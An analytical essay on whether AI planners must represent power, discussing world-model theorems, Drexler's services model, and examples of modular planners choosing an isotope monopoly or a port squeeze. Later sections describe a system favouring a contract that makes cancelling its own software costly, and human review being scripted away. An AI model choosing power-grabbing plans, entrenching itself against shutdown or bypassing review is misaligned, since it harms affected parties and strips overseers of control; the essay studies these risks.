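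In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says he may never have seen a maths paper with a more misleading title and summary than Conant and Ashby's paper on the theorem. Their proof assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. A regulator that copied its input to its output could count as a model. Conant and Ashby also say that a needlessly complicated regulator can do equally well without being a model. The theorem defines success as low entropy in the outcome, which is the wrong measure for a planner because a research programme that reliably cures nobody has an entropy of zero.

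Wentworth proves the stronger result that, under four conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of the system. First, the regulator makes the best possible decisions. Second, its information arrives in at least two batches, so it has to remember the first. Third, it stores as little as it can. Fourth, the problem it faces depends on the second batch, and the possible problems are varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter to at least one of them.

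The last condition fits an open-ended goal quite well. Suppose the planner reads reports in January and the foundation decides only in June whether to ask for cheaper drugs, faster trials or a bigger endowment. The planner's notes have to cover everything relevant to any of these requests, including the funders, who matter to the endowment. The other conditions fit less well, because no real planner makes perfect decisions and a large language model stores far more than the minimum.

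It is also not entirely clear what counts as having a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. In their own version of the theorem, an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model. This is a much weaker claim than saying an engineer could inspect the planner and find a representation of the funder inside it.

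### Planners that cope with change

Two more recent results from Google DeepMind are much more clearly about models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the state of the world. They then change the world in many ways, tell the agent what has changed, and require it to decide well each time without further training. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

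They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. The observer mixes the changes in different proportions until the agent's best decision flips, which happens at *p* = 1/3 in the funding example. If an observer made the funder gradually more generous and saw the planner start asking at 1/3, they would have good evidence that the planner's behaviour tracks the funder's generosity.

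The reconstruction is exact if the agent decides perfectly. Small mistakes in its decisions cause roughly proportional errors in the model, and some weak causal links may be lost. The model covers only things that influence the agent's score, so a planner scored on cancer results doesn't need to represent power that doesn't affect them.

However, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the score by first changing the world, which excludes the case of most interest here. Dividing a fixed budget between trials and simulations can fit this assumption, but asking a funder can't, because the request changes what the funder does, and that changes the results. They expect the theorem to extend to such cases, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that claims the result "even under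 mediation" in its title.

The agent must also cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. A planner that deals with only one generous funder needs to learn much less.

### Planners that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world the same and varies the goal. At each step, the agent's action moves the world from one state to another with some probability. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

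The theorem is that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If an action leads to a certain state with probability *P*, the error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof offers the agent a choice of bets. In a loose version for the funder, the planner must choose between two goals for a series of 100 requests, getting at most *r* grants or getting more than *r*. As *r* rises, the second goal becomes harder and the first easier, so at some point the planner should switch from the second to the first. Its first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and the value of *r* at which it switches shows the approval rate implied by its behaviour. If the funder agrees a third of the time, a competent planner would switch at about 33.

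The formula also shows how much a competent agent can fail to know. Take an agent with *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.1, which succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on sequences of up to 51 subgoals. For an event with a probability of 50%, the error is at most about 10 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 2 points, which is twice the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues make this point about rare events in general. A planner could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without representing a 1% chance that the foundation will cancel.

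They tested the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent looks only one step ahead, it can be optimal at goals it must reach with its next action even though its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. Roughly, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Similarly, in the allocation example, a planner that puts each unit wherever it adds the most results at the next step will fill the trials, move on to simulations and get the full 26 results. It doesn't need *p* because it will never write to the funder, since a request produces nothing at the next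 step.

This supports Ngo's emphasis on long episodes. Short-sighted planners can do without a model of the funder, but they lose the results that the funder's money would have bought. This also leaves room for the reply Ngo expects from Drexler. The theorem covers the whole path from goals to actions, which in a system of services runs through the planner and everything it directs. If the system as a whole is competent at long tasks, the model of the funder must be somewhere in it, but it could be in a separate service that predicts what funders do and sends the planner a number.

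How well that division would work depends on how often each part needs results from the other. A single number is enough if the funder's decision doesn't depend on the plan. But if the funder likes bold trials and dislikes simulations, *p* changes with every division of the budget, and the two services have to keep consulting each other. Ngo's trouble with dividing up his essay is a larger version of the same problem.

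### Do the theorems show that power must be represented?

The theorems concern whatever is in the agent's environment, not power in particular. An agent that could reach any position on a Go board as reliably as possible would have to encode the rules of Go very accurately but, like AlphaGo, would not need to encode anything about money or shutdown. If the environment includes budgets, permits and the people who control them, a competent agent has to encode how its actions affect those too. Whether a competent planner must model power therefore depends on its job, and spending $50 million on cancer research involves many funders and regulators.

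Even then, Richens and colleagues leave out some of the most important cases. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so their theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown or the most serious stakes, such as a patient's death, because neither can be reversed. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world, whereas a planner can't see what a funder intends. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a limited view.

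The paper also states that its theorems prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. A planner might work out the consequences of asking the funder, or it might have learned habits that happen to produce the same behaviour. The theorems therefore provide evidence about whether the planner represents power, but much less about whether it plans with that representation. They don't address whether it has aims of its own.

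The arithmetic is a better guide here than the theorems. A planner must represent power, at least crudely, if it can change its own resources and someone scores it on results far enough ahead for that change to improve its score. If either condition is missing, a planner that represents much less is enough.

### Useful is weaker than necessary

Carlsmith reaches a similar view without mathematics, though he argues only that strategic awareness is useful. Planning with a model of the world is a powerful way to get things done in complicated, unfamiliar situations that offer few chances for trial and error. Much of what people want from AI involves such situations, including selling products, running experiments and pursuing political goals. So do many of the smaller jobs involved, such as allocating resources and dealing with the people concerned. A system that understands what is going on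 and how it could change things will do these jobs better.

He gives usefulness more weight than his other reasons for expecting strategically aware planners, and says he would take considerable comfort from learning that such planners weren't especially useful. But another of his reasons has become more important since he wrote in 2021. He observed that training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. For planners built on large language models, what a planner *must* represent therefore matters less than what it does with what it already represents. The best evidence on that comes from giving these planners open-ended goals and observing what they do.

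Carlsmith's caution about arguing from how humans do things applies here too. Besides self-driving cars, he mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter but may plan much less than they appear to, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar carries out long, flexible strategies, but he couldn't tell whether it plans them in anything like the human sense. Similarly, a person asking for a grant imagines how the funder thinks, while software might use a spreadsheet of past decisions. Its model of the funder would be good enough to get the money but useless for almost anything else.

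## Whether a bounded planner can still produce a power-seeking plan

A planner's own task can be small and finite even when the instructions it gives others are large and open-ended. This makes it different from a translator, which delivers only a sentence however well it models human motives. In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, he and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued over whether the limits on a planner also apply to its plans.

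### The plan maker and the plan executor

Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting a few services and ending up with the dangerous agent. Shah replied that existing techniques all produce systems that optimise over a limited period, and he didn't see how connecting several of them would produce long-term optimisation. His example splits a long task between two services with bounded jobs. A plan maker thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Together they are generally intelligent, but Shah claimed that they would have none of the usual instrumental subgoals, such as gathering resources.

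Dai saw no reason why limiting the planner's working time would prevent a power-seeking plan. If asked for a plan to cure cancer, the planner could still return one that causes human extinction, presumably because that would also end cancer, and that deceives anyone who might interfere. He added that if the services were specially designed to accept correction, that design would matter much more than the fact that they were services. He also doubted that human review would prevent such plans from being carried out, because someone in a hurry to build a powerful agent would remove the part that makes plans suitable for people and have the planner write for machines instead.

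Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The subgoals were still there, but "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He felt that this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why, and offered two tentative reasons. One was that such subgoals appear in a plan only if someone tells the plan maker to maximise outcomes, and at this level it should be easier to ask for a goal "interpreted pragmatically and not literally". The other was that a plan is easier to inspect than the inside of an agent, so people should be able to spot and fix problems more easily. He thought the checks might become normal practice even among people in a hurry if they were easy enough, since nobody would gain much by removing them.

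Dai said he only vaguely understood this, and asked whether it was fair to call it an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah partly agreed. He thought the report contained supporting arguments, in an unfamiliar vocabulary, but didn't think they were strong enough that everyone should accept them.

Dai later asked why someone couldn't just connect a plan maker to an executor and both to the internet. Shah answered that this system would still differ from a single agent trained as a whole to pursue one goal, because what it pursued would depend on what people asked the plan maker to do. He granted that the difference "does not clearly solve any major problem".

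### Three plans for one scarce isotope

A small example shows why Shah had to concede. Suppose the foundation's researchers have a cancer treatment that uses one dose of a rare isotope per patient and cures half the patients. The world's only suitable reactor makes 1,000 doses a year. The programme can buy 400 of them, and other hospitals buy the remaining 600 for treatments of their own. The planner has three five-year plans, which all cost the same:

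- Plan A buys 400 doses every year. It treats 2,000 patients and cures 1,000.
- Plan B treats nobody for two years while the researchers develop a version that needs only half a dose. For the next three years, 400 doses a year are enough for 800 patients. It treats 2,400 and cures 1,200.
- Plan C signs an exclusive contract for everything the reactor makes. It treats 5,000 patients and cures 2,500.

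If the score is the number of patients the programme cures, the planner returns plan C, which would give the foundation control over something that every other hospital in the field needs. The planner could be a spreadsheet that sorts three numbers, with no goals for next week and nothing to gain if the foundation signs the contract.

Shah asks where long-term optimisation comes from. In this example, it comes from the score, which adds up five years of results, even though comparing the totals takes a fraction of a second.

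The Effective Altruism Forum essay *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing two easily confused claims. The convergent instrumental value thesis holds that power is useful for a relevant range of goals. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that superintelligent agents will pursue it. According to the essay, the strength of both depends on what goals the agents are likely to have and how rational they are. Plan C ranks highest if power is useful for curing patients, whether or not any agent would pursue power.

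Many recent arguments about what AI systems want therefore address a different question. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, traces people's intuitions about intelligence to biological evolution, which produced every intelligence they knew before AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, context-dependent targets of software, and says that a language model will sit there impassively forever if nobody asks it anything. Even if both are right, the planner still returns plan C when the foundation asks for the best cancer programme.

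*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can reason about an AI as though it had desires, even if it has none. Assuming that the spreadsheet "wants to cure as many of the programme's patients as possible" is enough to predict its answer, which is plan C every time. But the assumption is a poor guide to what the spreadsheet will do if the foundation rejects plan C, because something with that desire would argue or look for a way round the decision, and the spreadsheet does nothing.

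Plan C might also be bad for patients as a whole, because the other hospitals lose all 3,000 of their doses. The foundation could change the score to count everyone who is cured, at any hospital. The result then depends on how good the other hospitals' treatments are:

| Plan | Cured by the programme | Cured everywhere, if the others cure 30% | Cured everywhere, if the others cure 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
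| A | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| B | 1,200 | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| C | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Plan B gets the highest new score if the others cure half their patients, but plan C still does if they cure fewer than about 43%. So including the stakes for patients in the score doesn't rule out a power-seeking plan. The score rules out the monopoly only when it leads to more deaths overall, and it doesn't account for what the foundation could do with the monopoly later, such as dictating terms to every hospital that needs the isotope.

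### Which limits affect the plan

"Bounded" can refer to the planner's thinking time, the plan's duration, the means the plan may use or the outcome it is supposed to reach. The definition of a service limits the results, resources and time of the service's own work. In a later chapter, Drexler writes that developers conventionally limit an objective by purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. A planner that delivers one document in one hour fits the definition of a service even if nobody has put any of those limits on the plan.

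A limit on thinking time mostly restricts what the planner does for itself. Even there, Shah noted in his summary that a bounded service can still have instrumental subgoals if they help with the task before time runs out. A planner with an hour to work might gain from renting extra computers in the first five minutes, unless its computing is also capped. The limit has much less effect on the plan it produces. An hour may be too short to find an obscure scheme, but buying up the supply of something scarce is not obscure, and faster hardware lets the planner search more in the same hour.

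Limiting the plan's duration affects what it includes. If the exclusive contract took two years to arrange, a two-year plan would have no reason to include it. But if the contract starts at once, plan C wins even over a single year, curing 500 patients while plan A cures 200 and plan B cures none. A plan's effects can also outlast the period the planner scores. The contract could run for twenty years even if the planner scores only the first five, and the planner would have no reason to prefer a contract that expires. For the same reason, a short horizon doesn't protect against plans that do permanent damage in their last week.

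Limits on means work most directly. If the foundation says "use no more than 400 doses a year", that rules out plan C and the planner returns plan B. A ban on exclusive contracts would still allow the programme to buy the reactor. A cap on doses excludes both, but somebody first has to realise that the isotope needs a cap.

Limiting the outcome removes the reason for extra power only if the planner also treats some probability of success as good enough. Suppose the foundation asks for 1,100 cures and no more. Plans B and C both reach the target, so the planner has no reason to prefer plan C or to avoid it. But if the half-dose treatment has a 20% chance of failing, while the reactor's owner is almost certain to honour a contract, a planner that picks the plan most likely to reach 1,100 returns plan C again. Even with a target of 900, which plan A would normally reach, plan C has a larger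 margin for bad luck.

A commenter on Shah's summary brought up Google Maps, which suggests another limit. It searches for the best route and can plan around obstacles, but only the kinds its map represents. It will never suggest bribing a police officer to close a road, because its map doesn't include bribes. Restricting what a planner's model contains is a strong limit, but the cancer planner can't easily have it, because it needs to model suppliers and contracts to do its job.

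Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Shah's summary, thought that Dai's example broke the rules of the services model. He argued that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give software safely, and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. On this reading, the model is partly a way to structure software and partly some "not-yet-common sense" about what to ask of it. Safety then depends on the limits on means and outcomes, as the isotope example suggests it must. But Shah replied that a plan maker still counts as a service by his definition.

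After rereading the report, McCluskey came to think that senior decision makers would have a service that could plan for dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to it. He suspected that Drexler was being deliberately vague about its safeguards. He also pointed out that this relies on fairly responsible organisations developing such services well before anyone else has AI of equal power, and he called that assumption one of the weakest parts of the analysis. On his revised view, someone in Drexler's world could still make a broad request to a capable planner, and the safety of that request would depend on who is allowed to make it.

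### Drexler's case that instrumental subgoals are avoidable

The chapter on instrumental subgoals in Drexler's report starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. People usually take the thesis as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler also finds it reassuring, because it means such a machine could have a small goal. Bostrom claims that instrumental subgoals help with a wide range of goals, not all of them, and Drexler points to a condition in Bostrom's discussion, that the agent's goals concern the future. A translator's goal does not meet that condition, however intelligent the translator is.

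Drexler then argues that the jobs involved in running a system of services are also bounded. These include asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources and checking the quality of their work. He finds it hard to think of bounded human goals that something other than services would meet more readily. He sets aside goals that explicitly call for optimising the world.

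Drexler still expects the instrumental subgoals to appear, but as "tropisms", like a plant's growth towards light, and as services that people deliberately order. Self-driving cars avoid crashing, and software that does useful work without disrupting its own operation is less likely to be discarded. Security services protect other software from tampering but also let its owners upgrade or replace it. Competition improves hardware and algorithms through thousands of separate research tasks. AI systems acquire resources by selling something valuable, or through theft or fraud. The world economy already does all this, and he thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the economy has a will.

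The chapter makes a good case against the common inference that if a system of services gathers resources, an agent inside it must want them. But plan C doesn't fit either of Drexler's descriptions very well. A tropism emerges from many local incentives, whereas the planner worked out the monopoly as a single coherent plan. The monopoly may not be an intended service either, because the foundation asked for cures and may never have thought about controlling the isotope.

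For the cancer planner, finding out who controls the isotope, and whether they would sign an exclusive contract, is part of finding the programme that cures the most patients. Drexler argues that efficient training removes side activities, but these inquiries are part of the task, so training the planner harder on it will make the planner better at noticing monopolies. Similarly, in Minsky's chess example, the extra machinery would help whether an agent pursues it or a planner only includes it in a written plan.

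It also doesn't help that no component has the task of optimising the world, because the spreadsheet has no such task and still returns plan C. Drexler's chapter on planning, however, describes planning as the use of bounded means for ends that are "bounded in space, time, and value". This condition is much stronger because it limits the plan. "Advance cancer research" doesn't meet it until somebody decides how much progress is enough and what the programme may use. Drexler can therefore fairly say that the foundation's request is not yet the kind of task he was defending. But somebody or something then has to turn it into one, which includes deciding how many doses of isotope are too many.

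### Whether training would weed out strange plans

In his summary, Shah also argued on Drexler's behalf that a system under strong pressure to do one task well will usually find nothing useful when it considers weird plans, such as breaking out of the computer it runs on. Training will therefore favour systems that think about the task instead. A commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that breaking out is easy because every such computer is full of security holes. Shah replied that, in Drexler's model, competence requires practice, so a system would have to try breaking out several times before it got good at it, and each failed attempt would train it against trying again.

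Hobson was unimpressed by a system that gets stuck so easily. People can often tell that there should be a good plan in some direction, work it out and succeed on the first try. He also mentioned AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that nobody can build, which could play perfect chess as soon as it learned the rules.

Shah's summary of Drexler's model also objected that Drexler's case doesn't address the worry about systems that learn or plan while they are in use. In a review of the post about two years later, Shah wrote that he agreed with this objection even more. He credited Drexler with the important point that learning is separate from competence, but argued that a system that has to learn about something before acting on it needn't learn by visible failure. For example, a system that plans to take over the world by engineering a pandemic could learn genetics from textbooks and act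 only when it was confident that the plan would work.

The objection seems right for planners. A planner that compares plans in a model can find the option of an exclusive contract on its first day, without ever having signed one. The argument about practice applies better to systems that repeat learned behaviour, such as factory robots, because their training covers most of what they will do.

### Whether a problem in the plan is easier to fix

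Shah's suggestion that people could ask for a pragmatic interpretation has become easier to believe since 2019, because large language models usually understand that a request to cure cancer excludes killing everybody. Pragmatic interpretation is most helpful for ruling out plans that nobody would want. But exclusive supply contracts are ordinary business, and a conscientious human manager might recommend one, so a planner could still return plan C even if it interpreted the foundation's request exactly as that manager would.

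Reading the plan deals with this better if the plan includes the step "sign an exclusive contract". Suppose instead that the planner finds it cheaper to buy the isotope through forty middlemen, at 25 doses a year each. The programme still ends up with all 1,000 doses, but no single contract looks remarkable, even if the planner isn't hiding anything. The plan executor in Shah's example doesn't help, because it handles only the next step, which is an order for 25 doses. To notice the problem, somebody has to add up the forty orders and know how much the reactor makes.

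Dai worried that there would be nothing to read. Emails from Drexler, which Shah posted with permission under his summary, give this worry some support. Drexler wrote that services could work together in several ways, including by exchanging opaque vectors, which are lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Shah replied that tighter integration would make it harder to tell what a service knows or to notice malicious behaviour. In his 2023 essay on open agencies, Drexler called for plans that people can inspect, but developers can build a working system of services without that feature.

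The temptation to skip human review depends on how often the plan changes. A person could read a five-year research plan in a day, and as Shah said, removing that step would gain almost nothing. If the planner revises its orders every few minutes as prices move, human review would delay every revision, and somebody will suggest removing it. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where Drexler already expects machines to take over decisions, in trading and other fast competition, and fairly weak for a foundation that meets four times a year.

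Shah's "one level up" is right about what happens after somebody objects. If the foundation notices the monopoly, it can add a cap of 400 doses and run the planner again, and the planner returns plan B. It doesn't defend plan C or try to prevent the new instruction, as an agent that wanted the isotope might. But this advantage lasts only until the contract is signed. After that, the foundation can still change the plan just as easily, but the reactor's output is already committed under the contract, and the other hospitals have no isotope.

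## When services that are not agents add up to a strategically aware planner

The planner that recommended buying up the reactor's whole output only compared three plans. Somebody else had to write them, and the foundation had to sign the contract. A complete planning system would do those jobs too, and a designer who followed Drexler would give each one to a separate service. Carlsmith argues that such a system can still be an agent. In his example, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, four systems automate the long-term planning of a company's chief executive:

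- The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- The second generates plans that the first rates highly.
- The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical.
- The fourth breaks a plan into subtasks and assigns them to further systems.

Although none of the four services needs to pursue earnings, Carlsmith holds that the combination does, and that it plans agentically and with strategic awareness. In his example, somebody builds this agent on purpose, assembling it from parts to automate a chief executive's planning. He also points to similar examples in Drexler's report, so the two don't disagree about whether people could build such a system.

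### One decision in four parts

Suppose a shipping company tells such a system to find the plan with the highest earnings over ten years. The company and its rivals all use the only deep-water port on their coast, and the port is for sale. The system considers 10,000 plans, including these four (with invented figures):

| Plan | Predicted extra earnings | Judges predicted to approve |
|---|---|---|
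| Order six new ships | $120 million | 99% |
| Buy the port and charge everyone the same | $90 million | 95% |
| Buy the port and shut rivals out at once | $400 million | 10% |
| Buy the port and raise rivals' charges every year | $310 million | 82% |

The company wants the highest-earning plan that at least 80% of the judges would approve, so the system picks the last one.

Most of the model of power is in the earnings predictor. To arrive at $310 million, it has to represent that the rivals have nowhere else to unload, how much they would pay before giving up the route, and what the company could charge after that. An engineer could confirm that the estimate depends on the rivals' lack of alternatives by giving the predictor a false map with a second port 50 miles away. On that map, the rivals could move, so all three port plans would drop below $100 million and the system would order ships.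 The predictor estimates what each plan would earn but doesn't choose among them, and it would give the same estimates to a journalist investigating the port.

The plan generator may have no model of power. It could shuffle pieces of old business plans into 10,000 drafts, send them to the predictor and keep those that score well. Developers might find this slow and train the generator on the predictor's scores instead. The generator would then propose buying ports, railways and patents from the start, because such drafts had scored well, and the training would have copied some of the predictor's model of power into it.

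The third system represents power as people judge it. It predicts that judges will object when a company locks its rivals out overnight but will mostly tolerate a rise in charges every January. This filter removes the $400 million plan, but it also has to stay reliable when the search covers thousands of drafts. Suppose real judges would reject 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts, and the third system correctly rejects 99% of those, which still lets 20 bad plans through. If squeezing rivals is more profitable than any honest plan, the best-scoring plan that passes will be one of those 20.

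The fourth system divides the purchase into jobs, such as valuing the port, arranging a loan and approaching the owner before the rivals hear about it. It needs information about who controls what, but uses it only to make the chosen plan work. If the chosen plan had been the order for six ships, it would have divided that up in the same way.

The earnings predictor holds most of the model of power, but it only makes forecasts. A separate rule picks the highest-earning plan with at least 80% approval. A programmer could write that rule in one line, and it contains nothing about ports or rivals. Someone who inspected each part separately would therefore not find a dangerous planner.

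### Whether the system models its own shutdown

Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness also includes the question of what would happen if people tried to turn the planner off. Answering it isn't an explicit part of any of the four jobs. But a very good earnings predictor would take into account who makes the company's decisions in year six. If human managers would make worse decisions than the software, the predictor would forecast lower earnings with the software switched off.

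Suppose two versions of the port plan differ in only one clause. The first lets the directors cancel the planning software every year, and the second commits them to a ten-year contract for it with a large cancellation fee. If the predictor's estimate for the second version is $5 million higher, the system picks that version. The generator doesn't need to represent that it is part of that software, and none of the system's parts gains anything by surviving.

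This depends on a predictor that represents the planning software as a factor in earnings. A predictor trained only on the records of companies run by people might leave the software out, and the system would then model the port much better than its own position. A modular planner could easily have this uneven strategic awareness.

### Why the whole can qualify when the parts don't

On Carlsmith's account of agentic planning, many interacting systems can together form an agentic planner even if none of them is one on its own. But generating plans isn't enough to make a system an agentic planner, so a language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify just by doing that.

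The first clause seems hard to reject, since a person can plan a trip to San Francisco even though no single neuron does. The second clause keeps the definition from covering too much. Without it, a novelist who wrote a detailed plan for a bank robbery would count as a robber.

The plan generator is the hardest part to classify. It searches for outputs that score well, and Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may be an agent. Whether the generator is one depends on which of Drexler's two rules for scoring advice its developers use. It chooses outputs for their effects if they score it by what the company later earns, but not if they score its plans on the assumption that they will be accepted.

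Carlsmith doesn't require an agentic planner to use any particular algorithm. The system only has to work enough like a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. The shipping company's system easily meets this standard if nobody intervenes, because anyone who knows what the port is worth and what the judges will tolerate can predict that the system will buy the port. Carlsmith also says that unclear concepts in this area are one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. In this case, much of the confusion is about where the system ends, particularly whether it includes the person who approves the plan.

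### Who chooses and who carries it out

Suppose first that no person is involved. The sorting rule sends the winning plan to the fourth system, which assigns the work to other software, and the company owns a port by the end of the month. Together, the systems have made and carried out a plan in pursuit of earnings, using a model that includes power over rivals. By Carlsmith's definition, the combination is a strategically aware agentic planner.

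Now suppose that a director chooses the plan. The software gives her five plans with its estimates, and after reading them she orders the ships because she doesn't want to ruin the other firms. The four systems have only generated plans, so the second clause excludes them. The company as a whole, which includes her, still plans agentically. Carlsmith counts organisations in which people are a central part, such as companies and nations, as human actors, and notes that they aren't necessarily innocuous.

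Her choice depends on her view of what the company owes its rivals, which the software didn't supply. She still has little control over which plans are on the list, so she also needs the authority to reject all five.

In the third arrangement, the director approves plans by habit. Every Monday for four years, she has opened the plan at the top of the list and clicked "approve". Carlsmith says in a footnote that if a person's step doesn't meaningfully constrain or regulate what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI system performs it. In that case, the software counts as a strategically aware agentic planner, just as it does when no person is involved.

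The company can't tell from her record alone which arrangement it has. Two hundred straight approvals could mean that she never reads the plans, or that the plans were good. The company could find out by planting 20 plans that any attentive director would refuse. If she approves 19 of them, a script that clicks "approve" could replace her and nothing would change. If she refuses 18, she was a real constraint even while she was approving every plan.

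So a system can become an agentic planner without anybody improving its models. Suppose an employee, tired of waiting for the director, writes a script that sends the top plan directly to the fourth system on Mondays when the director is away. The predictor represents as much about power as it did before, but on those Mondays the software selects and executes plans by itself.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that pressure for efficiency will produce many such scripts, because people become a greater drag as the software gets faster and more sophisticated. He refers readers to a chapter where Drexler disagrees, arguing that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. But Drexler limits this argument to basic technology research and says that applications in the world bring different concerns, so it does not cover a system that buys ports.

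### Drexler's reply about utility functions

Drexler devotes a chapter to the idea that a collection of AI services amounts to one big agent. He says that informal discussions of AI safety have widely assumed that people can, should or even must model a system of rational AI agents as a single agent. He calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak".

Drexler starts from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Drexler points out that even an agent that never acts meets the conditions, as does one that acts only once, because it has no second choice to contradict the first. A service can therefore be rational in this sense and still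 have no goals beyond its present task.

He then describes predictive models that work as fixed functions, always giving the same output for the same input. Some predict the outcome of an action in a given situation, and others predict how much humans would approve of an outcome. These two kinds are roughly the first and third parts of Carlsmith's company planner.

The heart of his reply is that even rational parts don't have to add up to a rational whole. No standard method exists for combining the utilities of several agents into one, and game theory shows that rational agents can arrive at outcomes that are worse for all of them. Voting gives a simple example. Suppose three planning services vote on how the shipping company should spend $200 million:

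| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ships | Port | Warehouses |
| 2 | Port | Warehouses | Ships |
| 3 | Warehouses | Ships | Port |

In a vote among three services, ships beat the port by two votes to one, the port beats the warehouses, and the warehouses beat the ships. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits its choices. Drexler is right that people can't simply assume such a system maximises a utility function.

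This doesn't answer Carlsmith, though, because he says an agentic planner need not be "maximizing expected utility", and he set out to avoid relying on that idea. The three services show why he doesn't need it. Suppose the company doesn't have the $200 million yet but could borrow it. Every service needs the money for its first choice, so all three vote for the loan, even though as a group they have no consistent preference about what to buy.

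Carlsmith's planner doesn't have to combine utilities, because its parts all serve one score, predicted earnings, with one filter for approval. Drexler's argument is stronger for services that work for different clients with no common score, as firms do in an economy. It is weakest for a planner built to reach one large goal, which is the case that worries his critics.

Drexler also says in the chapter that clients and developers can set services to compete for a task or to criticise one another's proposals, and that fixed functions can't negotiate with each other, so they can't adapt their behaviour to collude. This is useful when one service is supposed to catch another's mistakes. But the four parts of the company planner don't need to collude to buy the port, because their designer already connected them for that purpose.

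He also objects that a group of agents differs in structure from a single agent, because a client can talk to one member of the group or to that member's competitor. The shipping company's directors could ask a second generator for other plans, or use the earnings predictor to estimate what the port would be worth if they never raised the charges. This is an advantage over a single opaque agent, but it doesn't stop the system from acting as an agent while it runs.

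Competition between parts doesn't settle whether the whole is an agent either. Departments compete for funding and political parties try to defeat each other, yet people predict companies and states quite well by treating each as having objectives. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit even treat the difficulty of combining members' attitudes as a reason to think groups can be agents. On their view, a group is an agent in its own right to the extent that its attitudes don't readily reduce to those of its members.

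Drexler refutes the claim that people *must* treat a system of services as one agent, but near the end of the chapter he grants that people could combine services to produce complex agent behaviour, including that of a single general agent. He adds that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, so the unintended emergence of bad agent behaviour "must be a real concern". He replies that researchers will have seen many smaller failures of this kind along the way, and won't suddenly face one world-changing agent with no experience. He may well be right, but he is arguing about how well people would cope with a strategically aware planner made of services, and so accepts that there could be one.

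### Dividing an agent into functions

A more neutral way to describe these systems comes from owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, an essay that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who posts under that name, wrote with a co-author. It lists four things people expect an agent to have: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to plan. In a person these are mixed together, but separate systems can supply them. For example:

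- Someone who asks a coach what to do keeps everything except the planning.
- A company that hires management consultants gets some of its understanding of the situation from them as well.
- An employer who orders a website supplies the goal, and the employee works out most of the rest.
- A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is the patient's.

In the shipping company, a line in the settings supplies the goal of high earnings. The two predictors supply the understanding, the generator and the fourth system do the planning, and the subtask software carries out the actions. The essay uses "scaffolding" for whatever connects these parts and passes information between them. The employee's script changed only the scaffolding, so inspecting the individual models would not have revealed the change.

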